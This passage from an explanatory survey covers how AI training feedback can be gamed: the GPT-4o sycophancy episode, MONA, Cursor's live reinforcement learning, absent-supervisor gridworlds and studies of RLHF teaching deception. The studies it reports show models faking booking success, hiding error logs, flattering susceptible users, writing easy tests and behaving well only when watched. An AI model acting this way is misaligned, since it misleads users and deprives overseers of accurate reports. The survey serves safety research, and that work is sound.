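This looks like the pattern from the shop, with approval before the consequences and disapproval after them, but the disapproval partly follows from how the researchers detected harm. The classifier counted an action as distorted only if the user expressed regret and linked it to the assistant's influence. People who express regret about advice are likely to rate it badly, so we can infer little from the low approval about users who acted on the advice and were content, or who never realised that it had harmed them.

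Users who had adopted false beliefs were an exception. They still approved of the conversations, and most expressed continued belief instead of regret. Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of those beliefs. In the RLHS experiment, the researchers told buyers that the television lacked 8K. Nobody similarly corrects a user who has come to believe in a conspiracy, so asking for a rating a month later might produce the same thumbs-up.

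The study is observational, so it can't show that risky answers caused the higher approval. Users chose which conversations to rate, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Users who ask an assistant to settle personal decisions may simply be more enthusiastic about it. Risky conversations got higher approval across all topics, so the popularity of some topics can't be the whole explanation. Many users also asked for this kind of help, with questions such as "what should I do?", and Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings may reflect a real wish to defer to someone else.

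Over the period, risky conversations became more common among those that users rated. Training on approval may have encouraged them, but different people may also have been leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations.

The researchers tested whether a reward model would favour risky answers. They had Claude Opus 4.5 draft 3,600 conversations that left room for a risky answer, and kept the 360 most likely to provoke one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 responses to each, and the researchers selected those scored highest by a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This selection didn't change the share of risky responses much. The reward model therefore didn't favour risky answers as users' ratings did, but it didn't select against them either.

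Some of the responses that counted as risky seem harmless. In one example, a tired user who hadn't eaten asked the assistant to "just decide for me". The reward model scored a reply that told the user to stop and eat higher than one that gave the same advice but left the decision to the user. The classifier used in this test also sometimes gave different labels to responses with no apparent difference.

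### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, shows what can happen when a company trains a model on thumbs-up ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Fortune reported that when one user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", the model called this "incredibly powerful".

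According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those already used in training. The company had found such ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1 and a flattering one 0, and users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings get 20% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, 0.88 to 0.18. If they get 70%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.63 to 0.58, although neither signal has changed.

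OpenAI also relied on immediate approval when it decided to release the update. It had tried the new model on a small group of users, and their ratings and usage suggested they liked it. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. Because it had used the same kind of approval in training, the users' approval was weak evidence that the training had gone well. An average rating can also hide differences between users, and a model may learn to single out those who are easy to please.

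OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had changed the model's standing instructions in response to the model's behavior, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up data. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It later wrote that it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on better measures of whether ChatGPT is useful in the long term.

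## Should the judge know how things turned out?

Waiting for the results gives a judge more information, but results depend partly on luck. Suppose the coding agent had searched the whole project for uses of the file before deleting it at step 7, and found none because the program builds the file's name while running. Deleting the file was a sensible decision, even though the result was bad. Another agent might carelessly delete the file without looking and do no harm because its project happened not to need it. Someone who sees only the test results will misjudge both agents. Even someone who sees the whole record may give the result too much weight, as psychologists have found with other kinds of decisions.

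### How knowing the outcome changes people's judgements

People who learn how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The post *Hindsight bias* describes a 1975 experiment in which five groups of students read about an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas. The researchers told four of the groups how it had ended, but gave each a different ending: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. The fifth group heard no ending. All the students then said how probable they would have thought each ending beforehand.

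Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) reports that people who were told an outcome rated it as more probable, even if it was unlikely or had not happened. Hearing the outcome also changed which details of the story seemed relevant to them. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that the tests failed may see an obvious warning in a line of the record that nobody would have noticed at step 7.

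Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists three. One from 2021, with 890 participants, found the bias again, but the other two, including one from 2025, did not.

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the person could have known when making it. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies that tested for it. Students read about medical decisions and gambles, along with their results. They understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. Even so, when the result was good, they rated the thinking as better and the decision-maker as more competent, and they were more willing to let that person decide for them.

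The first study had just 20 participants, who each rated 15 medical cases that differed only in the outcome and in who made the decision. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the study with 692 people and found the effect again. In the repeat, different people saw the good and bad outcomes. This is closer to how people rate AI systems, since a rater usually sees only one outcome.

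Lowering a rating after a failure can be reasonable. Suppose a judge doesn't know whether a plan works 90% or 60% of the time and thinks both equally likely. A plan that works 60% of the time fails four times as often as one that works 90% of the time, so after one failure the judge should be 80% sure that the plan's success rate is 60%. But if the judge already knows that the plan works 90% of the time, the failure is no reason to lower the rating. The students in Baron and Hershey's study were closer to the second situation.

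Memory can also distort ratings of long runs. According to the peak-end rule, which *PREFAB* (2026) applies to people labelling their own emotions, ratings of a past experience depend largely on its most intense moment and its end, not on its average. An assistant that works well for an hour and then writes a confusing summary could therefore get a lower rating than one that works poorly but ends with a clear summary.

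*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) raises the same concern about people who compare videos of an agent's behaviour. The researchers looped the two videos side by side with no time limit so that people could rewatch every part, but expected this to reduce the effect only partly.

### Do these biases affect judgements of AI systems?

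Few researchers have looked for these biases in judgements of AI systems, and most of them used language models as the judges. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) is the closest test with people. It analysed two earlier experiments in which a simulated robot checked buildings for danger and advised people whether to put on protective gear. The robot's sensor readings followed a script, so people with the same version of the robot got different results only because they made different choices about its advice.

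In the first experiment, 199 people rated the robot's benevolence and integrity on a seven-point scale after missions that covered 24 buildings. People who made more correct choices gave higher ratings, even after the researchers accounted for how often they followed the robot's advice. Each additional correct choice was associated with a benevolence rating about 0.13 points higher. However, the researchers didn't assign people to do well or badly, so those who liked the robot may have paid closer attention to it and made more correct choices as a result. People also rated the robot as a whole, not its individual actions. No published experiment seems to have shown people the same run of an agent with a lucky and an unlucky ending, then trained a model on each set of ratings.

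*TrajBias* (He, 2026) tested language models more directly, by making controlled changes to recorded runs of coding agents and having seven models score them. Information about the outcome raised some of the models' scores for the agent's process and lowered others. These shifts cancelled out on average, so a test that looked only at averages would have missed them. The models also penalised late errors more heavily than identical early ones.

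Telling a model to ignore the outcome may not help. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave language models tasks such as predicting stocks and told them to use nothing from after a certain date, but the models often drew on later events anyway. A developer who wants a foresight judgement from a model therefore has to keep the outcome out of its input. *Counsel* (2026) describes judges that, for each step of an agent's run, see what the agent saw and did but nothing from later steps.

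A judge that sees only the end of a run has the opposite problem. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. When a fault left the final reply unchanged, a language model that saw only the customer's request and that reply could not tell the faulty run from the original. It flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, but it flagged correct runs about as often.

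Agents that write lessons from their own runs can also mistake luck for a reason to change. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested this with 11 language models in 256 invented scenarios. Each scenario had two tools for a recurring task. In a log of at least 180 runs per tool, one had worked 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In some cases, the better tool had just failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, then a new session of the same model, given the lesson and the full log, chose a tool for the next run.

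The models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when they had the lesson from the failure, but in only 0.4% when they had an irrelevant note. A lucky success with the worse tool had no detectable effect of this kind. Most of the failure's effect came from scenarios where the models weren't told in the log that failures were independent, so they could reasonably suspect that the better tool had developed a fault. After reading its lesson from the failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

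Nakayashiki also told the models to judge the decision only by what the agent knew before the outcome, which reduced the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. The rate fell to 3.1% when Nakayashiki used the same instructions after successes and failures and let the model write that nothing needed to change.

### Luck averages out, but bias does not

Luck and bias can produce the same mistaken rating, but they affect training differently. Suppose plan A works 90% of the time and plan B works 60% of the time. A judge watches one run of each and prefers the one that worked. B wins only if it works and A fails, so among comparisons with a winner, its share is

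$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.06}{0.42} \approx 14\%$$

About one in seven of these judgements favours the worse plan, even though the judge is right about what happened. If the judge instead watches ten runs of each plan and prefers the one that worked more often, B's share of the judgements falls to about 3%. Collecting many single comparisons also works, because A wins 86% of them, and a reward model fitted to them with the Bradley-Terry formula would give A a score about 1.8 higher than B's.

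Now suppose an agent can take a risk that earns 10 with a 90% chance and otherwise loses 20, or a safe option that always earns 5. On average, the risk earns 9 − 2 = 7, so it is the better choice. But suppose the judge counts each failure as k times its real cost, perhaps because the failure looks foreseeable afterwards and the judge adds some blame for carelessness. The risk's average score is then

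$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 20k = 9 - 2k$$

The risk's average score is less than 5 whenever k is more than 2. If k is 3, the risk scores 3 on average, and training teaches the agent to refuse it. More runs bring the observed average closer to 3, which makes the agent more likely to learn the wrong answer. How large k is for people who judge AI systems is an open question.

Comparisons can create the opposite error, because a single comparison records which result was better but not by how much. If the judge sees one run of each option and picks the one that earned more, the risky option wins 90% of the time. It would still win 90% of the time if a failure lost 200 instead of 20, even though it would then lose 11 on average.

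A foresight judge isn't swayed by the luck of a particular run, but has to estimate the chances without seeing the outcome. Foresight can be an advantage when failures are rare. If a plan causes a disaster once in 1,000 runs, there is a 90% chance that 100 runs will show no disaster, in which case only a foresight judge would penalise the plan.

### MONA: approval without results

Results become a worse guide when the agent can influence how people measure them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a way to train agents without rewarding them for such influence. It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in an undesired way through two or more steps, none of which would be enough alone.

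In ordinary reinforcement learning, each action gets credit for the rewards that follow it. With MONA, training pushes the agent to choose the action a that maximises only the reward for the current step in situation s:

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer looks ahead but doesn't use the observed results of the action. TAMER similarly paired a far-sighted person with a myopic agent. Process supervision alone doesn't make an agent myopic, because an agent that adds up its step grades can still gain from an early step that makes later grades easier to earn.

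In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the code depended mainly on the share of the tests it passed, and the reward for the tests had only a tenth of the weight. Suppose both sets of tests in the table below are fully correct, but the model's code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the easy ones.

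| | Thorough tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reward for the code | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Credit for writing the tests, MONA | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training encourages a model to write easy tests, and MONA removes that incentive. In ten training runs with each method, models with ordinary training learned to write simple tests. They earned more reward than models trained with MONA, but their code was worse and did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to act as a "bad programmer" so that training would have something to improve, and they think this subtly affected what it learned.

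In the Camera Dropbox experiment, an agent pushes boxes into a hole on a small grid. It gets a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 on every step that doesn't put a box in the hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in, so the agent should earn about 1. But if it first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can collect the reward for two boxes. The overseer based its approval of each action on how valuable that action would be for an agent that behaved as intended, which was calculated.

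Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates for a neural-network version of this experiment, using data that Farquhar and colleagues released. Heath also tested approval from a learned model.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
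| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm what the released data contain, but Heath did not repeat the full neural-network training behind them. For the third row, two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour and to hacking, and the difference between these estimates was used as the approval. This agent didn't hack, but it also usually failed at the task, which left it little opportunity to hack. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once. With longer training, the agent might become more capable, or it might start hacking.

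Farquhar and colleagues also added random errors to the exact approval. As the errors grew, agents that looked only one step ahead did the task less reliably. Agents that planned somewhat further ahead still did well without hacking, but those that planned even further learned to block the camera.

### What MONA costs and what it misses

A MONA agent will almost always earn less measured reward than one with ordinary training. Some of the lost reward would have come from hacking, but some from good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later called it brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance.

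MONA can still do better than copying an expert. Suppose the overseer can work out how well an expert would do if they took over after each action. Farquhar and colleagues proved that an agent that always picks the best action by this measure will do at least as well as the expert, and as well as possible if the expert's policy is the best one. These results assume perfect training and accurate approval.

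MONA doesn't stop an agent from cheating in a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still write code that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected answers. An assistant could also win approval by flattering the overseer or making an action look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. They intend MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer follow. They don't recommend it for today's systems, where they think developers can usually detect and fix reward hacking.

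### What happens when approval depends on outcomes

An overseer might try to forecast better by finding out what an action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with loan applications. A model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan from the rewritten text alone. Another model penalised any mention of nationality. But nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly in the invented data, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

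With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but called for "careful consideration" of an English teacher with the same income and expenses. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the model's decisions changed. With MONA, the decisions stayed the same because the rewriting step received no reward from the later decision.

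The researchers then replaced the overseer's approval with a result. After each rewrite, a second model with fixed parameters made the loan decision, and the first model received that decision's score. Training still covered only one step at a time, but the hidden signals came back. The second model responded to the tone of the summaries, so a summary that hinted at nationality led to a higher score.

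Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to form approval, which they rank roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer decides whether to approve an action | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | The agent can't use plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The agent can't use good plans the overseer doesn't understand |
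| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task in an accurate simulator or in reality | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

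The main experiments used the second method, and the loan experiment with a fixed second model resembles the fourth. No one has tested whether safety falls steadily from the top of the list to the bottom. Heath left approval based on simulated outcomes to future work.

### When to use hindsight and when to use foresight

Hindsight simulation and MONA address different problems, though they seem to conflict. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, hindsight simulation made shopping assistants more honest by showing a simulated customer what it had bought. This removes the assistant's influence on the judge's forecast. MONA removes the reward for long plans that the judge can't follow, but the judge still has to make a forecast, and the assistant can still mislead the judge.

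An accurate simulator brings back the problem that MONA was designed to solve. If the programming model writes easy tests, the simulator will predict that its code passes them all, and a judge who sees that result will approve of the tests. The more accurately the simulator predicts the measured result, the more closely the training resembles ordinary reinforcement learning. A simulator that left out the effect of easy tests would give the model no reason to write them. In the shop, accuracy didn't cause this problem, because the assistant couldn't tamper with the outcome, which showed whether the television met the customer's need.

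Hindsight simulation therefore suits short exchanges where people can recognise a good result and the main danger is that the assistant will mislead them about it. MONA suits longer tasks where people can judge each step but the agent could interfere with how its results are measured. For future systems more capable than people, Farquhar and colleagues think it is safer to keep foresight and deal with flattery in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools for checking answers. Neither method is enough if people can neither judge the steps nor trust the results.

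A judge can sometimes get the benefit of hindsight without seeing the outcome. The television's resolution was already fixed when the customer was talking to the assistant, so a judge with the manufacturer's specifications could have spotted the false 8K claim immediately. For the deletion at step 7, the judge could search the project and run the program as it stood before the deletion to see which files it opens, without seeing the failed tests at step 19. Such checks wouldn't work for advice whose results depend on later events.

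## What gaps does each kind of feedback leave for a model to exploit?

Training raises the score the program records, and no kind of feedback captures everything a developer cares about. The program may discard some runs, people may be absent part of the time, or a reviewer may see only the final message. In each case, a model can score better without doing better work. It doesn't need to plan this, because its behaviour varies a little from run to run and training makes the higher-scoring versions more likely.

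### Training on what users do next

Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, partly on the reactions of people who are using it for real work. The main attraction of this method is that the person directing an agent is hard to simulate, while the computer it works on is easy to simulate. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the training cycle. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, turns the users' reactions into rewards, and uses those to adjust the model. It then runs automatic tests and releases the new version if it hasn't become significantly worse.

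The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day, and nearly all the data comes from the version it is training. Jackson and colleagues expect that older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor used this method to improve Composer 1.5 and compared versions on live users. The agent's edits stayed in users' code more often (+2.28%), users sent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages (−3.13%), and delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor published no sample sizes or margins of error for these figures.

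Composer also exploited two gaps in the reward. One arose because the program originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Those runs never received a negative reward, so Composer learned to write broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

As with stopped runs, discarding these examples skewed what the model learned. Suppose a task is so hard that valid attempts nearly always fail, and the model writes a broken call 5% of the time. Each of those failures makes valid calls less probable, while a broken call changes nothing because the program discards it. The probabilities have to add up to 100%, so broken calls become more common without ever being rewarded. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

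Composer learned to exploit the other gap by putting off risky edits and asking the user to clarify the request. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. If a good edit earns 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0, an edit with a 40% chance of being good is worth −0.2 on average, so asking is better. At 70%, the edit is worth 0.4, so editing is better. An agent should ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in Cursor's reward, which the company doesn't explain, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward to stop it.

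Jackson and colleagues argue that live training creates more opportunities for reward hacking but also makes it harder to sustain. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but real users want their work done and will complain, which alerts developers to the hack. This works for failures that users notice and dislike, but not for failures they can't see or that please them. It is also less reassuring about the questions, which Cursor found by watching its own statistics.

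*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a video recommendation system, argues that training on users' real reactions is less open to reward hacking than training on a reward model's predictions. In live tests, training on real reactions raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for the reward model. But watch time is itself a user reaction, so the difference doesn't show that viewers were better off.

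*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often users will give a chatbot's answers a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate. But the paper warns that this reward model mainly measures positive tone, and recommends separate checks for accuracy and safety.

Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor expects future agents to work in the background for hours, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, because users would judge a complete result instead of a single edit. An agent that kept asking questions would then have no result to show, but users would see less of the work behind the results they did get.

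### Approval from users who are easy to please

Users differ in what they approve of, and a model that can tell them apart can treat them differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already received safety training. Other language models simulated the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training made approved answers more probable and disapproved ones less probable, and the researchers repeated the process with each new version.

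In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the assistant mentioned the error, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as if nothing had happened.

In another setting, users told the assistant about a harmful habit or wish. Most approved of sensible advice, but some approved only if the assistant encouraged the habit or wish. Even when just 2% of users were in this second group, the model learned to encourage that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The users' background descriptions hinted at who was easily led, but the result held without those hints.

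Even a group this small can affect what the model learns. If 2% of users are susceptible, 20 of every 1,000 conversations would be with them. Giving everyone sensible advice would earn 980 thumbs-ups, while treating the two groups differently would earn 1,000. The change is also easy to miss. A reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible users, and the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

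The repairs that Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly:

- Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests, which could give developers false confidence.
- Removing conversations that another model judged harmful often helped. In the booking task, it stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

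All the users in this study were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their reactions were unrealistic. They argue that a model could still learn to target real users if even a small minority reacted this way. They also expect paid raters to be harder to target, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it. Later evidence from real products, such as Claude users' high approval of risky conversations, is consistent with the concern but doesn't show targeting. After its sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this happened generally. The company also decided that problems such as deception could block a release even when tests on users look good.

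### When nobody is watching

A live judge can't always be there. In 2017, DeepMind researchers built a small test of what an agent learns when supervision comes and goes. In the "absent supervisor" task from Leike, Martic and colleagues' *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. The short route crosses a forbidden tile. A supervisor is present in half of the runs and deducts 30 for stepping on the tile, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. The designers want it to take the long route every time. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the scores for each route:

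| Route | Recorded score, supervisor present | Recorded score, supervisor absent | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Short | 17 | 47 | 17 |

An agent that always takes the long route averages 41. An agent that takes the long route only under supervision has a recorded average of 44 but a true average of 29. Both learning algorithms that Leike and colleagues tested took the short route when the supervisor was absent.

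Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections to fix this. If the agent can't tell which runs a supervisor will inspect, and the chance of an inspection is q, the short route is worth 47 − 30q on average. This falls below 41 when q is above 0.2, so inspecting slightly more than one run in five would be enough. With a penalty of 300, slightly more than one in 50 would be enough. If the agent can detect which runs will be inspected, it again has an incentive to take the short route on the others.

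Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a text version of this task without explaining the goal or the rewards. Four models that hadn't been trained on the task, including GPT-5-mini, preferred the short route whether or not the supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini's average recorded score was 28 and its average true score was 13, not far from the 32 and 17 of an agent that always takes the short route.

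Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models on the recorded reward. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, earned a recorded reward of about 40 and a true reward of about 25, closer to the 44 and 29 of an agent that behaves well only when supervised. Training therefore seems to have taught the model to adjust its behavior to whether the supervisor is present. Calculating credit for each step separately gave the same pattern in a smaller model, and prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed it. They blame a lack of exploration, but more exploration wouldn't remove the incentive, because the short route earns 6 more points in unsupervised runs.

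Models also learned shortcuts in two of their other tasks. On a racetrack, each clockwise move onto an arrow earned 3 and each step carried a penalty of 1, so stepping onto an arrow and back gained 1 every two steps. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned this loop and made almost no progress around the track. On an island where falling into the water ended the run, most of the models learned to head for the water, which ended the step penalties early.

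Commercial models may have other cues about when a reward applies. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, said the model can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one and then behaves differently during training, trying tricks that might earn more reward.

### What a reviewer can't see

A review after the run avoids the problem of an absent supervisor, but the reviewer may see only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what RLHF teaches in this situation. In one example, an agent installs software and a person judges it from a log. The agent can hide error messages, so an empty log could mean that the installation failed or that the agent never tried.

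Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. The installation works 60% of the time. A success scores 1, not trying scores 0, and a failure with a visible error scores −1. A hidden failure scores −1.5 because the user doesn't know there is anything to fix. When the log is empty, the reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the agent didn't try, and so scores the run −0.3.

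| What the agent does | Average score from the reviewer | True average |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Doesn't try | −0.30 | 0.00 |

Training on these scores teaches the agent to hide errors, even though the reviewer scores every log honestly. If the reviewer raised their estimate of the chance of a hidden failure to 90%, hiding errors would earn an average score of only 0.06, and the agent would learn to show them.

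But suspicion has its own cost. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, a successful installation normally leaves no message. A reviewer who takes silence as a sign that the agent did nothing will teach it to produce long logs that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues call hiding failures "deceptive inflation" and the wasteful effort to look good "overjustification". They proved that if RLHF prefers a worse policy to the best one in such a setting, the worse policy must show at least one of these faults. The proof rests on an identity:

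$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \overline{E}^{+} - \overline{E}^{-}$$

J is a policy's true average value, and J_obs is its average value as the reviewer sees it. E⁺ is how much the reviewer overestimates runs on average, and E⁻ is how much they underestimate them. The worse policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best one, so J_obs − J is larger for it. Since this difference equals E⁺ − E⁻, the worse policy must have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. In the example, hiding errors raises E⁺ from 0 to 0.48. The proof assumes unlimited feedback and a log that always looks the same after the same events.

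One possible fix is to give the training program information about what the reviewer couldn't see and what they probably believed about it. In four small tests, ordinary RLHF never learned the best policy. A version given the reviewer's beliefs learned it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. Sometimes even a perfect account of the reviewer's beliefs isn't enough, because two outcomes with different values look identical. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the idea further but acknowledges that nobody can model people's beliefs precisely in practice.

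More recent work tries instead to show the judge the missing part of the run. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model, the monitor, to read the agent's full record and report any deception. A third model, the verifier, checks each report against the record. The monitor receives a reward of c for a correct accusation, 0 for correctly reporting that nothing was wrong, and −c for a mistake. The agent loses reward for each accusation the verifier accepts. In the installation example, hiding errors raises the agent's reward by an average of 0.28 per run, and all of that gain comes from the 40% of runs that fail. A penalty of more than 0.7 for each hidden failure would therefore outweigh the gain.

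Li and colleagues proved that a correct report still earns the monitor more than a wrong one when the verifier makes mistakes, as long as its average scores are always off by less than c/2. The penalty also has to outweigh what the agent gains from deception. The team tested the method on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters in role-playing, search and shopping tasks. Compared with the best alternative, it reduced deception by 26.0% more in role-playing, and raised success without deception by 15.3% in search and 39.8% in shopping. The gains persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger one. The method can't catch anything that the record leaves out.

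### What a reviewer has no time to check

Even a complete record is of limited use to someone in a hurry. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to check a model's work from before and after its RLHF training. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide whether an answer about a long passage was right. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run tests on it. The table shows how often people accepted wrong work.

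| Task and reward used in training | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People's approval of all the work rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share of correct work barely changed. People spent at least as long on the later programs, so lack of effort doesn't explain this. In the reading task, the trained model argued for wrong answers more consistently and with more convincing invented evidence. In the programming task, its faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the few simple tests people wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often.

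Later work challenges how much this reveals about ordinary RLHF. The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the training program cut the reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to find the answer, so the policy could hardly learn to answer correctly. The reward model received no passage at all, so it could only score arguments on whether they sounded good. Wen and colleagues replied that the reward model's limited information was part of the design, since real reviewers can't check everything either.

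The critics repeated the training for the general reward model with a newer language model, full passages and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed at about 50%. With the short passages restored, accuracy hardly improved, but it didn't fall as the reward rose, so part of the original effect came from other details of the set-up. The critics tested only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the study with human participants. They also found that the program had cut off about a third of the programming problems.

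The people in the original study did accept more wrong answers, so the experiment still shows what can happen when neither the model nor its judge has the evidence, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens when both have it. The critics agree that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and point to systems trained on users' ratings as real cases.

### Gaps and repairs

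The table collects these gaps and the ones from earlier sections. Most of the repairs have worked only in small experiments, and several create a new gap.

| Feedback | Typical gap | Known repair |
|---|---|---|
| Live ratings | The model collects praise in a loop, or behaves well only under supervision | Myopic learning or tasks without episodes; inspections the model can't predict |
| Users' behaviour | Discarded runs and unwritten work carry no penalty | Count invalid actions as failures; monitor how often the model acts |
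| Users' approval | The model pleases susceptible users in harmful ways | Add other rewards and behaviour tests; filters help only partly |
| Takeovers | A bonus for human control rewards mistakes that provoke takeovers | Keep the bonus out of the value of earlier actions |
| Stops | The model learns to avoid or provoke stops and overrides | Use learning rules that ignore interruptions |
| Ratings before the outcome | The model inflates people's expectations | Show the judge a simulated or real outcome |
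| Review of part of a run | The model hides failures or produces needless evidence of its work | Have a monitor read the full record, and check its reports |
| Hurried review | Wrong work becomes more convincing | Give judges the source material and more time; reward checked correctness |
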